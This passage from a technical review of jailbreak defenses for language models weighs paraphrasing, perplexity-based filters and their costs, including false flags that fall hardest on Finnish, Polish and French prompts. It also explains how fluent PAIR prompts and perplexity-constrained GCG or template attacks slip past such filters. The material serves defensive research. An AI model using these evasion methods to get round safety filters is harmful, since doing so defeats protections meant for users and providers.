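The delay was much larger in Mia and colleagues' agent. Paraphrasing raised the average response time from 72 to 131 seconds on Qwen3.5-4B and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B. Average token use rose from 2,286 to 4,224 on Qwen and from 298 to 1,097 on Llama. SmoothLLM took 825 seconds on Qwen, more than 11 times as long as the agent took with no defense. The reported token count rose by less than 30%, so it probably leaves out most of the perturbed copies of the prompt that SmoothLLM runs.

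Other kinds of defense can also use many extra tokens. *SecurityLingua* (2025) reports that erase-and-check, which removes parts of a prompt and checks what remains, added about 9,000 tokens per query.

The overhead of paraphrasing depends strongly on the length of the prompt, which these averages don't show. Suppose a user wants a 300-token summary of a 10,000-token contract. Before the target can start, the paraphraser has to write about 10,000 tokens, more than 30 times as many as the summary. An agent may also read new text at every step of a task, and Mia and colleagues point out that it may incur the overhead again each time.

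### Rewriting only suspicious prompts

Because paraphrasing lowers quality, Jain and colleagues recommend using it together with a detector, so that the paraphraser rewrites only suspicious prompts. They tested a detector based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ,

log PPL(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

A perplexity of 20 means the model predicted the text as well, on average, as if each token were a choice among 20 equally likely ones. Ordinary sentences score low, and GCG's gibberish scores very high.

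The filter flags a prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity among AdvBench's plain harmful requests, so it flagged none of them. A second version checks the prompt in windows of ten tokens, so a long, fluent request cannot hide a short burst of gibberish. On five 2023 models, the windowed version caught every GCG suffix.

It also flagged an average of 8.9% of AlpacaEval's harmless prompts. The researchers consider it untenable for a service to reject so many requests, but paraphrasing them is much less harmful. If f is the share of ordinary prompts that the filter flags and d is the loss from paraphrasing one, then

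average loss = f × d = 8.9% × 10% ≈ 0.9%.

The 8.9% false-flag rate is an average over the five models, while the 10% is for Vicuna. With Vicuna's own false-flag rate of 14.8%, the loss is about 1.5% (14.8% × 10%). For Guanaco, the loss is about 2.4% (16.2% × 15%).

The calculation assumes that paraphrasing harms flagged prompts no more than others, which is doubtful. Code, tables and unusual names can look improbable to a language model, and a paraphraser can easily damage them. If the loss on flagged prompts were 30%, the average loss would be 2.7%.

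A better filter can flag far fewer ordinary prompts. Boreiko and colleagues' filter, which stopped nearly all static GCG suffixes, passes 99.9% of ordinary text. It uses counts of neighboring token pairs in a trillion tokens of text, so it needs a table lookup rather than a language model. With so few false flags, paraphrasing the flagged prompts would have almost no effect on ordinary requests on average.

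But the filter affects some languages much more than others. It was based on text that was officially all English. When the researchers translated 300 test requests into other languages, it wrongly flagged 69% in Finnish, 52% in Polish and 38% in French, compared with 0.3% in English. It flagged none in Chinese or Korean. Someone writing in Finnish would have most prompts paraphrased, even if the average loss over all users looked tiny.

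### Fluent attacks avoid the paraphraser

The more serious weakness is that the filter looks for gibberish, and many jailbreaks don't contain any. Let u be the share of attack prompts that the filter misses, A₀ the attack's success rate with no defense and A_P its success rate after paraphrasing. If the missed prompts are otherwise typical of the attack,

ASR = u × A₀ + (1 − u) × A_P.

For static GCG suffixes, u is close to zero, so selective paraphrasing protects about as well as paraphrasing everything. PAIR's prompts are readable, so u is close to one and selective paraphrasing gives almost no protection. In Wang and colleagues' test on Vicuna-13B, it would leave static PAIR's success rate near 92%, compared with 20% when every prompt is paraphrased.

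An attacker can also try to optimize strings that pass the filter. In an early attempt, Jain and colleagues added perplexity to the loss that GCG minimizes, but only 20% of the resulting strings passed the windowed filter, and the attack then worked about as well as a plain request. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens helped. These attacks succeeded 52% of the time on average before filtering, but only about a third of the strings passed the filter.

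Later attacks did much better. When Boreiko and colleagues restricted GCG to token swaps that pass their filter, its average success rate over ten models fell only from 28% to 24%. Their adapted template attack, described earlier, remained far stronger.

Paraphrasing only flagged prompts, rather than every prompt, makes the attacker's task easier in one respect. An optimized string that passes the filter never reaches the paraphraser, so it doesn't have to work after paraphrasing.

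A provider can respond with a stricter threshold. When Boreiko and colleagues set their filter to pass 95% of ordinary text, the template attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B stayed at roughly 25% or below in a test with 50 requests. Few services could accept blocking 5% of ordinary prompts, but if they paraphrased those prompts instead and lost 10% in quality on each, average quality would fall by only 0.5%. Flagged attacks would then also be paraphrased rather than blocked, so some could still succeed, and fluent attacks such as PAIR's would still mostly pass the filter.

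The system needs a signal other than perplexity to catch readable attacks. Ji and colleagues' learned policy provides one, and a safety classifier could provide another. The system can refuse prompts that the classifier scores as clearly harmful, so paraphrasing is most useful for prompts with borderline scores.
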